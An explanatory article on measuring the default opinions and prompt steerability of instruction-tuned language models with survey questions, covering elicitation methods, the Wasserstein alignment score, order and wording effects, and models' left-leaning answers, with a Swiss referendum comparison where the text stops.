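# How instruction-tuned language models answer opinion surveys, and how far prompts can change the answers

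## How is an opinion survey put to a language model?

Researchers take multiple-choice questions that a polling organisation has already put to thousands of people, give the same questions to a language model, and compare the two sets of answers. For any stretch of text, the model computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character. After a survey question, the model therefore has a probability for "A", another for "B" and so on, which researchers can compare with the percentages in the poll.

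Researchers want to know how a model answers a neutrally worded question that names no perspective and no user (its default answer). They also want to know how far its answers change when the prompt (the text given to the model) asks for another perspective. Later studies build on the framework that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) set out in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They use the word "opinions" only for brevity. They hold that a model has no opinions of its own and that its answers reflect those of the internet users who wrote the training text, the paid workers who rated its output, and its designers.

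### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow requests and behave as an assistant. All training after the base model is called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, illustrates the difference with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, completes it with George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

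Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model further, using the same method on different text. Developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

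In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of several answers they prefer, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those preferences. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The method gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

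Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method for mathematics problems, using 64 answers per prompt. GRPO specifies how rewards change the model, but not what earns a reward. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed it, later used it in general post-training, and the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits GRPO with bringing the model closer to human preferences.

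Current models usually go through several of these stages. Lambert describes a common sequence of supervised fine-tuning for the question-and-answer format, then preference training for style, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Two models described as "instruction-tuned" may therefore have been trained quite differently.

Two features of preference training matter when surveying a model. First, the preferences come from a small and particular group of people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of those contractors and the researchers, not to any broader notion of human values. Second, according to Rafailov and colleagues, the drift penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in its answers. Without the penalty,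 they write, the model may collapse onto a single high-reward answer. On an opinion question, one option would then take nearly all the probability.

### The OpinionQA questions

To find out whose views language models reflect, Santurkar and colleagues built a dataset called OpinionQA. It contains 1,498 questions from 15 polls that Pew Research, a US polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021. The topics include guns, driverless vehicles, gender, race, privacy, trust in science, family life and foreign policy. The respondents belong to Pew's American Trends Panel, about 10,000 people whom Pew recruited by mail from a random sample of US addresses. Each poll had roughly 2,500 to 10,200 respondents.

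For each question, the dataset gives the answer distribution, which is the share of all respondents who chose each option, weighted to correct for uneven sampling. It also gives this distribution for each of 60 demographic groups, such as Republicans and people over 65. The researchers defined the groups by traits including age, education, income, race, religion, party and political ideology.

Using a pollster's questions has clear advantages over writing new ones. Pew's staff choose topics of public interest, test the wording in focus groups and interviews, and often run an open-ended pilot to learn which answer options people need. Human answers are also already available for comparison. However, the dataset is in English and covers only the United States, and respondents may adjust their answers towards what seems socially acceptable.

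Researchers also give a model each question on its own, whereas a panel member works through a whole questionnaire. Pew warns that earlier questions can influence later answers. Santurkar and colleagues rewrote questions that relied on a previous one and dropped those whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer. They kept other edits to a minimum.

The nine models tested came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, and had between 350 million and 178 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All belong to the GPT-3 generation and have long been superseded, but researchers still use the procedure.

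### From answer letters to an answer distribution

The prompt is a multiple-choice question with the options in Pew's order, a letter before each, and "Answer:" at the end, so the model's next token should be a letter. The researchers record the log probability the model assigns to each letter at that position, without having it generate any text.

In one example, researchers asked text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The prompt included a line telling the model to answer as a Democrat.

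| Letter | Option | Log probability | Share after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A great deal | −0.6 | 55% |
| B | A fair amount | −0.8 | 45% |
| C | Not too much | −13.4 | 0.00015% |
| D | Not at all | −14.8 | 0.00004% |

Pew's list has a fifth option, "Refused", under the letter E. The researchers exclude it because refusing has no place on a scale that runs from "a great deal" to "not at all". To get the model's answer distribution for the question, they raise e to the power of each remaining number, which turns −0.6 into 0.549 and −0.8 into 0.449, and divide each result by the total so that the four shares add up to one. They compute the refusal rate separately by dividing the probability of E by the total probability of all five letters.

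The procedure forces the model to pick a listed option without commenting on it, and the calculation ignores anything else the model might have begun to write. Even a model inclined to open with a remark about being an AI would be given a distribution over A to D, computed from whatever probability was left for the letters. Santurkar and colleagues checked how much was left and found that the letters together received at least about 30% of the probability on average, and notably more in models tuned on human feedback. That is enough to show that the distributions are not pure noise, though at the low end most of the probability went to other text.

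A smaller difficulty was that OpenAI's interface returned the log probabilities of only the 100 most likely tokens, and AI21's only the top 10, so an unlikely answer letter could be missing. The researchers gave a missing letter the largest probability it could have had, which was either the lowest probability on the list or the total probability of all unlisted tokens, whichever was smaller.

### Surveying a model without its token probabilities

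Limited access to token probabilities is still an obstacle. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) notes that most providers return log probabilities only for the top few tokens. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) includes a commercial model whose interface offers no token probabilities and no control over temperature, the setting that determines how random the choice of each token is.

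When a model's answer probabilities can't be read directly, asking the same question many times and counting the answers gives an estimate. At temperature 1, each answer's share approaches its probability as the number of samples grows, whereas at temperature 0 the model keeps giving its most likely answer. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5 on a rating scale where they were available and otherwise drew ten samples at temperature 1. With ten samples, shares can move only in steps of ten percentage points, and an option with a true probability of 5% will be absent from about six in ten sets.

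Sampling is also inefficient when the model strongly favours one answer. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* asked Llama 3.3 70B in 300 separate requests to name one destination for travellers leaving a particular airport, and got only two different destinations. A single request for the whole distribution produced 35. The comparison is evidence about the spread of the answers but not their accuracy, because it measured them against the model's own stated distribution.

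Another approach lets the model answer in its own words and has a second model, the judge, assign each reply to an option. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) did this with simulated interviews. The interviewed model never saw the options, so their order could not affect its answers. The weakness of this approach is that any miscoding by the judge distorts the answer distribution. In that study, agreement between the judge and an expert reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. First-token probabilities nevertheless supported the same main findings. In the human-rights study, two people checked 100 codings by the judge, GPT-4.1, and only four were two or more points away from either person's rating on the five-point scale.

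A researcher can also ask the model to state the distribution of answers, for instance as a percentage for each option. This seems to work well for instruction-tuned models if the aim is to match human data. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, compared stated distributions with first-token probabilities and found that stated distributions scored higher for every instruction-tuned model tested. Base models did reasonably well on token probabilities, so the benchmark uses those for base models and stated distributions for instruction-tuned ones.

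But asking for percentages changes the question. A model that puts support for a policy at 40% is estimating what other people think rather than giving its own default answer. Some prompts make this explicit. *Survey Response Generation* (2025), which compares token probabilities, stated distributions and open answers that are coded later, includes German prompts that cast the model as a political scientist predicting the answers. A good result with these prompts shows knowledge of a population, but it is poor evidence about which view the model would express to a user who asked for one.

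Reasoning adds a further choice, because many models now reason in writing before they answer, so their first token is not an answer. In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, the model first wrote two to four sentences of reasoning in the first person. The researchers then added the same cue as in the direct condition, where the model answered without reasoning, and read the probability of "YES" at that point. The two conditions differ only in the reasoning, so any gap between the scores comes from it.

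### The alignment score

Once the people and the model each have an answer distribution, the researcher needs a measure of how close the two are. Santurkar and colleagues use the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work here means the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it travels along the scale. With N options the distance can be at most N − 1, when everything must travel from one end to the other. For a single question the score is

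alignment = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1)

and the score for a set of questions is the average over them. A value of 1 means identical distributions. The word "alignment" has a narrow sense here: closeness of answers to those of some stated group of people.

Suppose that respondents split 40/30/20/10 over four ordered options and a model splits 70/20/10/0. Because the options are ordered, a quick way to calculate the distance between the two distributions is to keep a running total of each from left to right and sum the gaps between the totals at each option.

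| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Model | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Humans, running total | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Model, running total | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gap | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The gaps sum to 0.6. Dividing by 3 gives 0.2, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.80. The distance can also be worked out by moving the probability by hand. The model puts 0.3 too much probability on the first option, and moving 0.1 of it by one step, 0.1 by two and 0.1 by three gives the same total, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6.

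Survey options usually have an order. The Wasserstein distance was chosen because it takes that order into account, while common measures of difference ignore it. For example, every respondent might answer "a great deal", while one model puts all its probability on "a fair amount" and another puts all of it on "not at all". Total variation distance, which compares the distributions option by option, is the same for both models, and so is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory. The score based on the Wasserstein distance is 0.67 for the model that is one step off and 0 for the model at the far end of the scale.

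When a question offers "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad", the researchers number the first two 1 and 2 and place "neither good nor bad" between them at 1.5.

A model can score high without sharing the respondents' leaning. Against the same 40/30/20/10 split, a model with no leaning, at 25% on each option, would score 0.83. That is slightly more than the model in the table, even though that model ranks the options in the same order as the respondents. A model that put 100% on the respondents' favourite option would score 0.67. The score depends on how well a model matches both the spread and the leaning of the respondents' answers, so it cannot show which of the two the model got wrong.

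### Representativeness, steerability and the three prompts

Representativeness is the alignment score between a model's default answer distributions and those of a population, averaged over the questions. The population can be all respondents or one group, such as people with a postgraduate degree. No model can score 1 for every group, because the groups disagree. In the 2023 results, the group scores ranged from about 0.66 to 0.84, and OpenAI's tuned models mostly scored below its base models. For comparison, Santurkar and colleagues also scored human groups against each other, and found that most models matched the US public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

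Steerability is how well the model matches a group when the prompt asks it to. To measure this, the researchers put a short context, in one of three forms, before the question.

| Prompt | How it conveys the group | Example for Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| QA | An earlier survey question, already answered | Pew's question on party affiliation, with the letter for "Democrat" filled in |
| BIO | A self-description in free text | "In politics today, I consider myself a Democrat." |
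| PORTRAY | An instruction to play the part | "Answer the following question as if in politics today, you considered yourself a Democrat." |

Later work calls all of these persona prompts. The QA form suits a base model because the model only has to continue a partly completed questionnaire. PORTRAY relies on the model following instructions.

Santurkar and colleagues tested steering for 22 groups on 500 questions where those groups often disagree. For each question they computed the alignment score under all three prompts, kept the highest, and averaged these best scores. Steering brought most models somewhat closer to the target group. But choosing the best prompt for each question requires the human answers, which someone using the model to predict unknown opinions would not have. The averaged score is an upper bound on what any one of the three prompts would achieve alone. Default representativeness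 was measured with only one prompt, so part of any gain from steering may come from taking the best of three.

The researchers describe their dataset and metrics as probes to help developers understand a model and users spot groups it represents badly. They warn against treating the probes as a benchmark to "be indiscriminately optimized", because perfectly matching some groups could mean reproducing racist views, and even an exact match with the US public may not be what anyone wants from an assistant. Steerability helps with personalisation, but a model that readily adopts each user's politics could also deepen polarisation and create echo chambers. The researchers leave open whether a leaning measured through multiple-choice answers would also appear in ordinary conversation.

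## Do a model's survey answers measure anything stable?

A pollster who reverses the order of the options, or asks for a "view" instead of an "opinion", expects roughly the same result from the same people. If small edits like these change a model's answers substantially, then a score for how closely it matches the US public partly reflects the wording and order of the questionnaire. Several groups tested this in 2023 and 2024 on models that developers have since replaced, and most of their results suggested that the answers were unstable. Work from 2026 finds some of the same problems in newer models, though it rarely repeats the old experiments exactly.

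### Option order and answer letters

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's yearly demographic survey. The questions covered topics such as sex, education, health insurance and income. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and had between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. Like Santurkar and colleagues, the researchers recorded the probability of each answer letter. They compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

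The researchers first presented the options in the Census Bureau's order and measured the entropy of each answer distribution, which is how spread out the answers are. They scaled it from 0, where one option gets all the probability, to 1, where all options are equally likely. Among people, entropy depends heavily on the question. Americans split almost evenly on sex, but nearly all of them answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past twelve months. For each base model, entropy was about the same on both questions. It rose with model size but hardly changed with the content of the question, so the researchers suspected that the layout was driving the answers.

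To test whether the option letters affect a model's answers, the researchers shuffled the options while leaving the letters in alphabetical order. A model that responds only to content should then choose each letter equally often. The researchers define a model's A-bias as the gap between its average probability of choosing "A" and that equal share. Every model had a substantial A-bias. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and it was about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models.

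Averaging a model's answers over all the orders removes the bias. Two invented models and a yes/no question show what can be left afterwards.

| | "Yes" when it is option A | "Yes" when it is option B | Average | A-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Model 2 | 90% | 60% | 75% | 15 points |

Model 1 chooses based only on the option's letter, so averaging its responses across different option orders gives an even split. Model 2 also leans towards "A", but it favours one of the answers too, and that preference remains after averaging.

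The real base models looked like Model 1. After averaging, their entropy was close to 1 on nearly every question, whatever their size. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, so the content had some effect, but their answers were still more evenly spread than those of the census population. For most models, instruction tuning brought the answers no closer to the census, and the exceptions all had more than 70 billion parameters. Even for GPT-4, whose answers were closest to the census, only 6 of the 25 answer distributions were closer to the census than to an even split.

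These questions are about the respondent's own life. A model has no such life, so an even split is a sensible answer, and the result might therefore overstate the problem for opinion questions. But when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues extended their analysis to Pew's opinion polls and two international surveys, groups with evenly spread answers again appeared most similar to the models.

It is less clear how much order bias affects newer models. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on question formats in *GYROval* and report that the favoured letter differs between models. In one test they describe, LLaMA-30B chose "A" 34.6% of the time and "D" 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured "C", choosing it 32.3% of the time. A correction that assumes models favour "A" would therefore fail on some of them. Telling the model that the options are in random order does not help,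 nor does having it reason first. In another experiment in the review, GPT-4 chose the same position up to 91.67% of the time, and the bias disappeared only when the experimenters averaged over all 32 versions of the prompt.

In *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, order bias could be mistaken for a value. Twenty models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 224 short scenarios. Each scenario offers two defensible courses of action, one of which counts towards a secular or an "emancipative" outlook. An automatic word check could identify the counted option in 141 scenarios, and that option came second in 129 of them. A model that tends to choose the second option would therefore look more secular and more emancipative than it is. Didenko and colleagues kept the order fixed after a pilot study found no substantial order effect, but they did not preserve the pilot's sample size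 or results. They acknowledge the possible bias and plan a rerun with both orders.

### The first token and the written answer

Using the probabilities of the answer letters to measure a model's opinions assumes that the most probable letter matches the answer the model would give in writing. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested this assumption on 414 OpinionQA questions, chosen because they ask for views on public issues. They asked six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families each question ten times, with the options shuffled. For every request, they recorded the most probable letter and the option that the full written reply supported. A classifier trained on hand-labelled replies identified the supported option with 99% accuracy.

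For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the most probable letter and the written reply disagreed in 66.2% of cases. The rate fell with model size, to 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals explain much of the disagreement. In its written replies, the smallest model declined to answer about half the questions, but its most probable letter was often not the one for "Refused". Many mismatches remained even when the model did answer.

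Stricter instructions helped in most cases, but including an example of the answer format made the results worse. When the prompt contained a dummy question ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method recorded "C" as Llama 2 70B's answer about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under a plain instruction to start with a letter. In five of the six models, the written answers also changed less than the first-token answers when the options were reordered. For instruction-tuned models of that generation, the written reply was therefore more reliable and closer to what a user would see.

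Probabilities also have to be turned into answers before they can be analysed as survey data. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) audited fourteen "decision models", a new type of language model that gives a probability for every point on a rating scale instead of writing text. They compared these with 47 ordinary text-generating models. The benchmark was a 68-item workplace survey of 263 Lithuanian employees, covering job performance, engagement and attitudes to change. Each model answered on behalf of 100 of these employees, given eleven facts about each, such as age, education and position. The audit therefore tests how well models substitute for human respondents, not what they answer by default, but the difficulties with turning probabilities into answers apply to both.

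The researchers scored each set of simulated answers from 0 to 1 on five properties:

- the distribution of answers to each item
- the correlations between items
- the reliability of one scale
- an indirect effect of attitudes on performance, through engagement
- differences between demographic groups.

They then converted the same probabilities into answers in three ways: by rounding the average scale point, by choosing the most probable point, and by drawing a point at random according to the probabilities.

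| Decision model | Rounded average | Most probable point | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.681 | 0.786 | 0.700 |
| Mercury Decide | 0.636 | 0.623 | 0.761 |
| Decider v1.1 27B | 0.660 | 0.579 | 0.517 |

Mercury Decide scores higher than Jev with random draws but well below it with either of the other methods, although the models are the same. Random draws reproduced the spread of human answers much better for every model, but they reproduced the correlations between items worse. This is because each item is a separate draw, so a simulated employee who draws "very engaged" on one question is no more likely to draw it on the next than the profile alone implies. Part of Jev's high score with the most probable point is probably luck, because most of the gain comes from the indirect effect, the noisiest of the five properties.

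One model in the audit, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, was available both as written answers and as probabilities. The two matched the human answer distributions about equally well (0.69 for written answers and 0.68 for probabilities), but the written answers scored 0.57 on the correlations between items, while the probabilities scored 0.34. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė could not confirm that the two services run the same model, and the prompts differed in language and format. Their comparison is therefore weaker than that of Wang and colleagues, who took both readings from one model and one prompt.

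### Rewording, typing errors and agreement

People's answers also depend on wording, in ways that survey researchers have documented. If models' answers shifted in the same directions, their sensitivity to prompts might even count as realistic. To test this, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, built 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions from Pew's polls. Some pairs contained a change known to shift people's answers.

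| Change to the question | Usual effect on people |
|---|---|
| "Wouldn't you agree that ...?" replaces a neutral choice | More of them agree |
| "Forbid" replaces "not allow" | Answers shift, though the meaning is the same |
| The options appear in reverse order | Options near the top of a written list gain |
| "Don't know" joins a scale that has a middle option | Some people without a view leave the middle option |
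| The middle option disappears | Answers move to the mild options on either side |

Other pairs differed only in typing errors or scrambled letters inside words, which people can easily read through. The researchers collected 50 answers per question from each of nine models, all from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, and tested whether the average change in the answers differed from zero.

No model followed the human pattern on all five changes, and typing errors significantly shifted every model's answers. The base version of Llama 2 70B was the most human-like, but it still reacted to typing errors in three of the five sets of questions. The Llama 2 chat models, which were trained with human feedback, changed their answers less than their base versions did when the wording changed in ways that matter to people, except when the middle option was missing. They changed their answers more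 when the text contained errors. Where both versions reacted significantly to an error, the chat model's reaction was larger in 23 of 29 cases, and 81% larger on average.

Some of the altered questions differ by more than the intended word, which weakens the comparison with people. In Tjuatja and colleagues' example for "forbid", the original question describes voting as a privilege that the state can limit, while the altered version calls it a fundamental right. A model that answered the two differently might be responding to this change in substance. The typing errors provide clearer evidence, and they mean that Pew's careful testing of its questions on people gives little assurance that the questions will work on models.

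Evidence on a tendency to agree is more recent. Psychological questionnaires often include reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less of the trait being measured. Someone who agrees with "I enjoy parties" should disagree with "I avoid crowds". Didenko and colleagues report a study by Meyer and colleagues that gave 29 such questionnaires to 56 instruction-tuned models. In people, scores on the two kinds of item correlated negatively, between −0.69 and −0.82, as expected. In the models the correlation was positive, between 0.61 and 0.81, so a model that rated one set of statements highly tended to rate their opposites highly too. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers to this kind of response bias, compared with 9% to 16% in people.

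The Lithuanian audit supports the same conclusion. GPT-6 Luna's answers shifted towards agreement by 0.53 human standard deviations when it wrote them and by 1.48 when it returned probabilities. All the items also correlated too strongly in the text-generating models' answers, at 0.36 on average for the median model compared with 0.22 among the employees. Newer models did not do better, and in 5 of 10 product lines the latest release scored below an earlier one by more than sampling noise.

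The best text-generating model in the audit, MiniMax M3, had an overall score of 0.813, about the same as a simple statistical model fitted to other employees' answers (0.824). This is limited evidence of the model's quality, because a score based on 100 respondents cannot distinguish the best models from a fresh sample of real people. A stricter test measured how well decision models' probabilities predicted each employee's answers. All fourteen decision models did worse than a forecast that ignored the employee and used the answer frequencies of other respondents. This is partly because the eleven facts in the profile have little predictive value, since a regression on them improved the forecast by only 1.0%.

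Some comparisons between models are more stable than the scores. *GYROval* varied the model's role in a scenario. On average, the models chose the secular or emancipative option 57% of the time when acting on a user's behalf and 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour. The rankings of the twenty models still agreed across roles and topics more than they would by chance. The same was true across languages and temperatures for the eleven models that also answered in Russian and at a second temperature. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role. Rankings in the middle of the table varied much more, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, moved from 4th to 18th on the secular scale depending on its role. The benchmark did not test rewording, which may well be the larger source of variation.

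### Forced choices and free answers

Many studies of political leaning use the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must agree or disagree with each one, mildly or strongly, with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found twelve earlier studies that had used the test on language models. Ten prompted the model to pick one of the four options, and only three tested robustness beyond repeating the same prompts.

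Röttger and colleagues first gave ten instruction-tuned models the propositions without instructing them to choose an answer. Four models gave no valid answer to any proposition, and the most compliant gave valid answers to 75.8%. Of 100 invalid answers the researchers read, 95 included a statement that the model could not hold an opinion, 63 included arguments for both sides, and only 6 were outright refusals. When prompts warned that the user would lose their job if the model did not choose, one version of GPT-3.5 gave more valid answers, the Llama 2 models gave fewer, and GPT-4 gave almost none.

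Next they tried ten wordings of the opening question on the two most compliant models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. When they asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition, its economic score fell from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. Across the ten wordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 14.

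Finally, they asked the models to take a clear stance in free text, for instance in a blog post. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any proposition. A tendency to agree with listed options, a tendency to disagree in free text, or both, would explain this one-sided shift better than a change in political views. The format also affected the models' apparent ideology, with most changes towards the right on economics and the libertarian end on social questions.

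Researchers still use the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent and manageable way to compare many models, but accepts that four fixed options cannot capture a reasoned position. It also cites evidence that models lean the same way on other political questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' results are compatible with part of this defence, because both of their models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings, although their exact positions and many of their individual answers changed.

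A few months later, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reported a more favourable result in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They generated more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics in four languages, and measured how much a model's answer distributions changed between paraphrases, between related questions on one topic, between translations, and between multiple-choice and free-text answers. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as the 165 human participants, or more so. On related questions about one topic, Llama 3 70B had an average inconsistency of 0.19, compared with 0.29 for the participants, on a scale where 0.46 means complete reversal. Inconsistency varied widely by topic, from roughly 0 on women's rights to about 0.4 on euthanasia.

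Model size probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Röttger and colleagues ran their rewording and free-text tests on GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter model, and Moore and colleagues did not claim consistency for models that small. How consistency is measured also matters. If a model goes from answering yes 60% of the time to 40%, its majority answer changes, which Röttger and colleagues would count as a contradiction, but the distance between the two distributions is only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person gives a single answer each time, so switching from yes to no counts as a distance of 1, which tends to make people look less consistent than models.

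High consistency does not always mean that a model has a view. Moore and colleagues found base models more consistent than their fine-tuned versions, with Llama 3 70B scoring 0.12 before fine-tuning. But a model that split its probability evenly among the answers to every question would score as perfectly consistent, and the census experiment suggests that base models often come close to an even split. The most convincing evidence of stability is a clear leaning that persists across wordings. Moore and colleagues found this mainly on uncontroversial topics, while survey researchers usually want to know about controversial ones.

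*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence about forced choice. The researchers asked 24 models which of two values matters more, using pairs drawn from 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They ran one version in which the model had to choose and another in which it could also answer "equal preference" or "depends". When these extra answers were available, models used them in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons. Under forced choice, each of those comparisons would have counted as a preference for one of the values.

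Mahajan and colleagues then tested whether the remaining preferences predicted models' choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. They ranked the 16 values by each model's stated preferences and compared this ranking with its forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could decline to state a preference, so the preferences it stated voluntarily did help predict its choices in the dilemmas. But when models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, many did so in nearly all of them. The correlation then dropped to around zero or below because few decisive choices were left for ranking the values.

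A neutral answer is not necessarily truer, because developers train models to be even-handed, and answering "depends" could be as much a habit as choosing "A". Free-text answers do not resolve this uncertainty. Didenko and colleagues cite a test of open models in which a standard values questionnaire and free-text responses to situations gave almost unrelated value rankings for the same model, with a median correlation of 0.04 across 14 cases. This supports Röttger and colleagues' advice to test models in the setting of interest and limit claims to that setting.

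### What reliable elicitation costs

Asking every question in both option orders doubles the number of requests. For a yes/no question, this balances the positions completely. On a five-point scale, the middle option stays in the middle, so reversing the order can't detect a tendency to choose the third letter. Rotating the options through every position takes five requests per question, and using every possible order takes 120. Didenko and colleagues consider reordering the only workable remedy for commercial models that return only text. Researchers can offset some of the extra requests by repeating identical prompts less often. In *GYROval*, each model answered every scenario at least 30 times at temperature 0, and the thousands of answers from a typical model held about as much information as 227 independent ones.

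Asking each of the 1,498 OpinionQA questions in two orders and five wordings takes 14,980 requests per model. Rewording also makes the comparison with human answers less valid, because the people in the poll answered only Pew's version. A new wording may fix a quirk in how the model reads the question, or it may introduce a difference that can't be detected from the human data. Keeping Pew's wording as one of the five and reporting the range of results across all of them at least shows how much the model's answers depend on wording.

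An abstention option reduces the usable data, because answers such as "depends", like refusals, have to be left out of the alignment score. For some models in *Mind the Gap*, it left no usable answers at all. A practical compromise is to run the survey with and without the option and publish the neutral rate next to the forced result. A leaning based on forced answers means much less if the model would have abstained 90% of the time.

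Free-text answers have to be classified by a person or a program. Wang and colleagues found that simple text matching classified only 55% of replies correctly. A classifier trained on 80 hand-labelled replies reached 96%, so little hand-labelling may be needed. A free-text check still needs several wordings of the prompt. Röttger and colleagues found that rephrasing the request for an essay produced contradictory stances on 10 propositions for Mistral and 13 for GPT-3.5.

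Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend fixing and reporting the method for turning probabilities into answers before scoring. This takes no extra work, and an analyst who chooses the method afterwards can choose which flaw in the simulated sample will not show up in the score.

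## What do instruction-tuned models answer when no perspective is specified?

Current instruction-tuned models mostly give left-of-centre answers to political questionnaires. Researchers reported this in 2023 for the first popular chatbots, and models from 2025 and 2026 still show it. The lean is weaker or depends more on the topic when models vote on specific bills, play a role or write an essay. The user is anonymous in all the tests below, and a model may answer differently when it is given information about the user.

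### Swiss questionnaire answers and referendum votes

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared two kinds of political question in Switzerland. The first came from Smartvote, an online questionnaire that voters use to find candidates who share their views. Sixty-six models from 27 families answered 67 policy questions from the 2023 parliamentary election. The prompts were in German, gave arguments for and against each proposal, and required one of four answers from "yes" to "no". Barmettler compared the models' answers with those of 184 elected members of the National Council, a chamber of the Swiss parliament.

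The models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, the two parties furthest to the left, and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Barmettler also placed models and politicians on a map, using a statistical method that finds the directions in which the politicians' answers differ most. All 66 models fell in one small area to the left of parliament's average, and the parties nearest to the middle of that area were the Green Liberals and the Centre. The models' lean to the left is therefore clear but moderate. It was significant in 9 of 13 policy categories, all except democracy and media, security, foreign policy, and ethics.

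The models also resembled one another closely. Flagship models from 19 families agreed with each other 92.3% on average, compared with 88.6% for politicians within the same party. On these Swiss questions in German, Barmettler found no detectable difference by the developer's country or by whether the model was openly available, although other researchers have argued that Chinese and Western models reflect the politics of the places where they were developed.

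The second set of questions came from 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main test, nine flagship models received the title and date of each vote and the summary paragraph from the government's official booklet, and had to answer yes or no. Barmettler dropped Gemini 3.1 Pro because it refused 98% of these requests, and compared the other eight models' votes with the parties' official recommendations.

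On the referendums, the models agreed most with parties in the centre. For each model, Barmettler correlated the parties' left-right positions with the model's agreement with them. The average correlation was −0.77 on Smartvote, where agreement fell towards the right, and +0.34 on the referendums. With only six parties per correlation, none of the eight referendum values was significant on its own, but all eight models shifted in the same direction. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre on Smartvote, but 22 points less on the referendums.

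### Why the two results differ

Barmettler suggests that models agree with progressive principles but not with the policies that would carry them out, once the trade-offs are visible. Left-wing parties recommend "yes" to change more often than other parties do, so a model that rejects more proposals when given a concrete bill would move towards the centre-right without becoming more conservative in any other sense.

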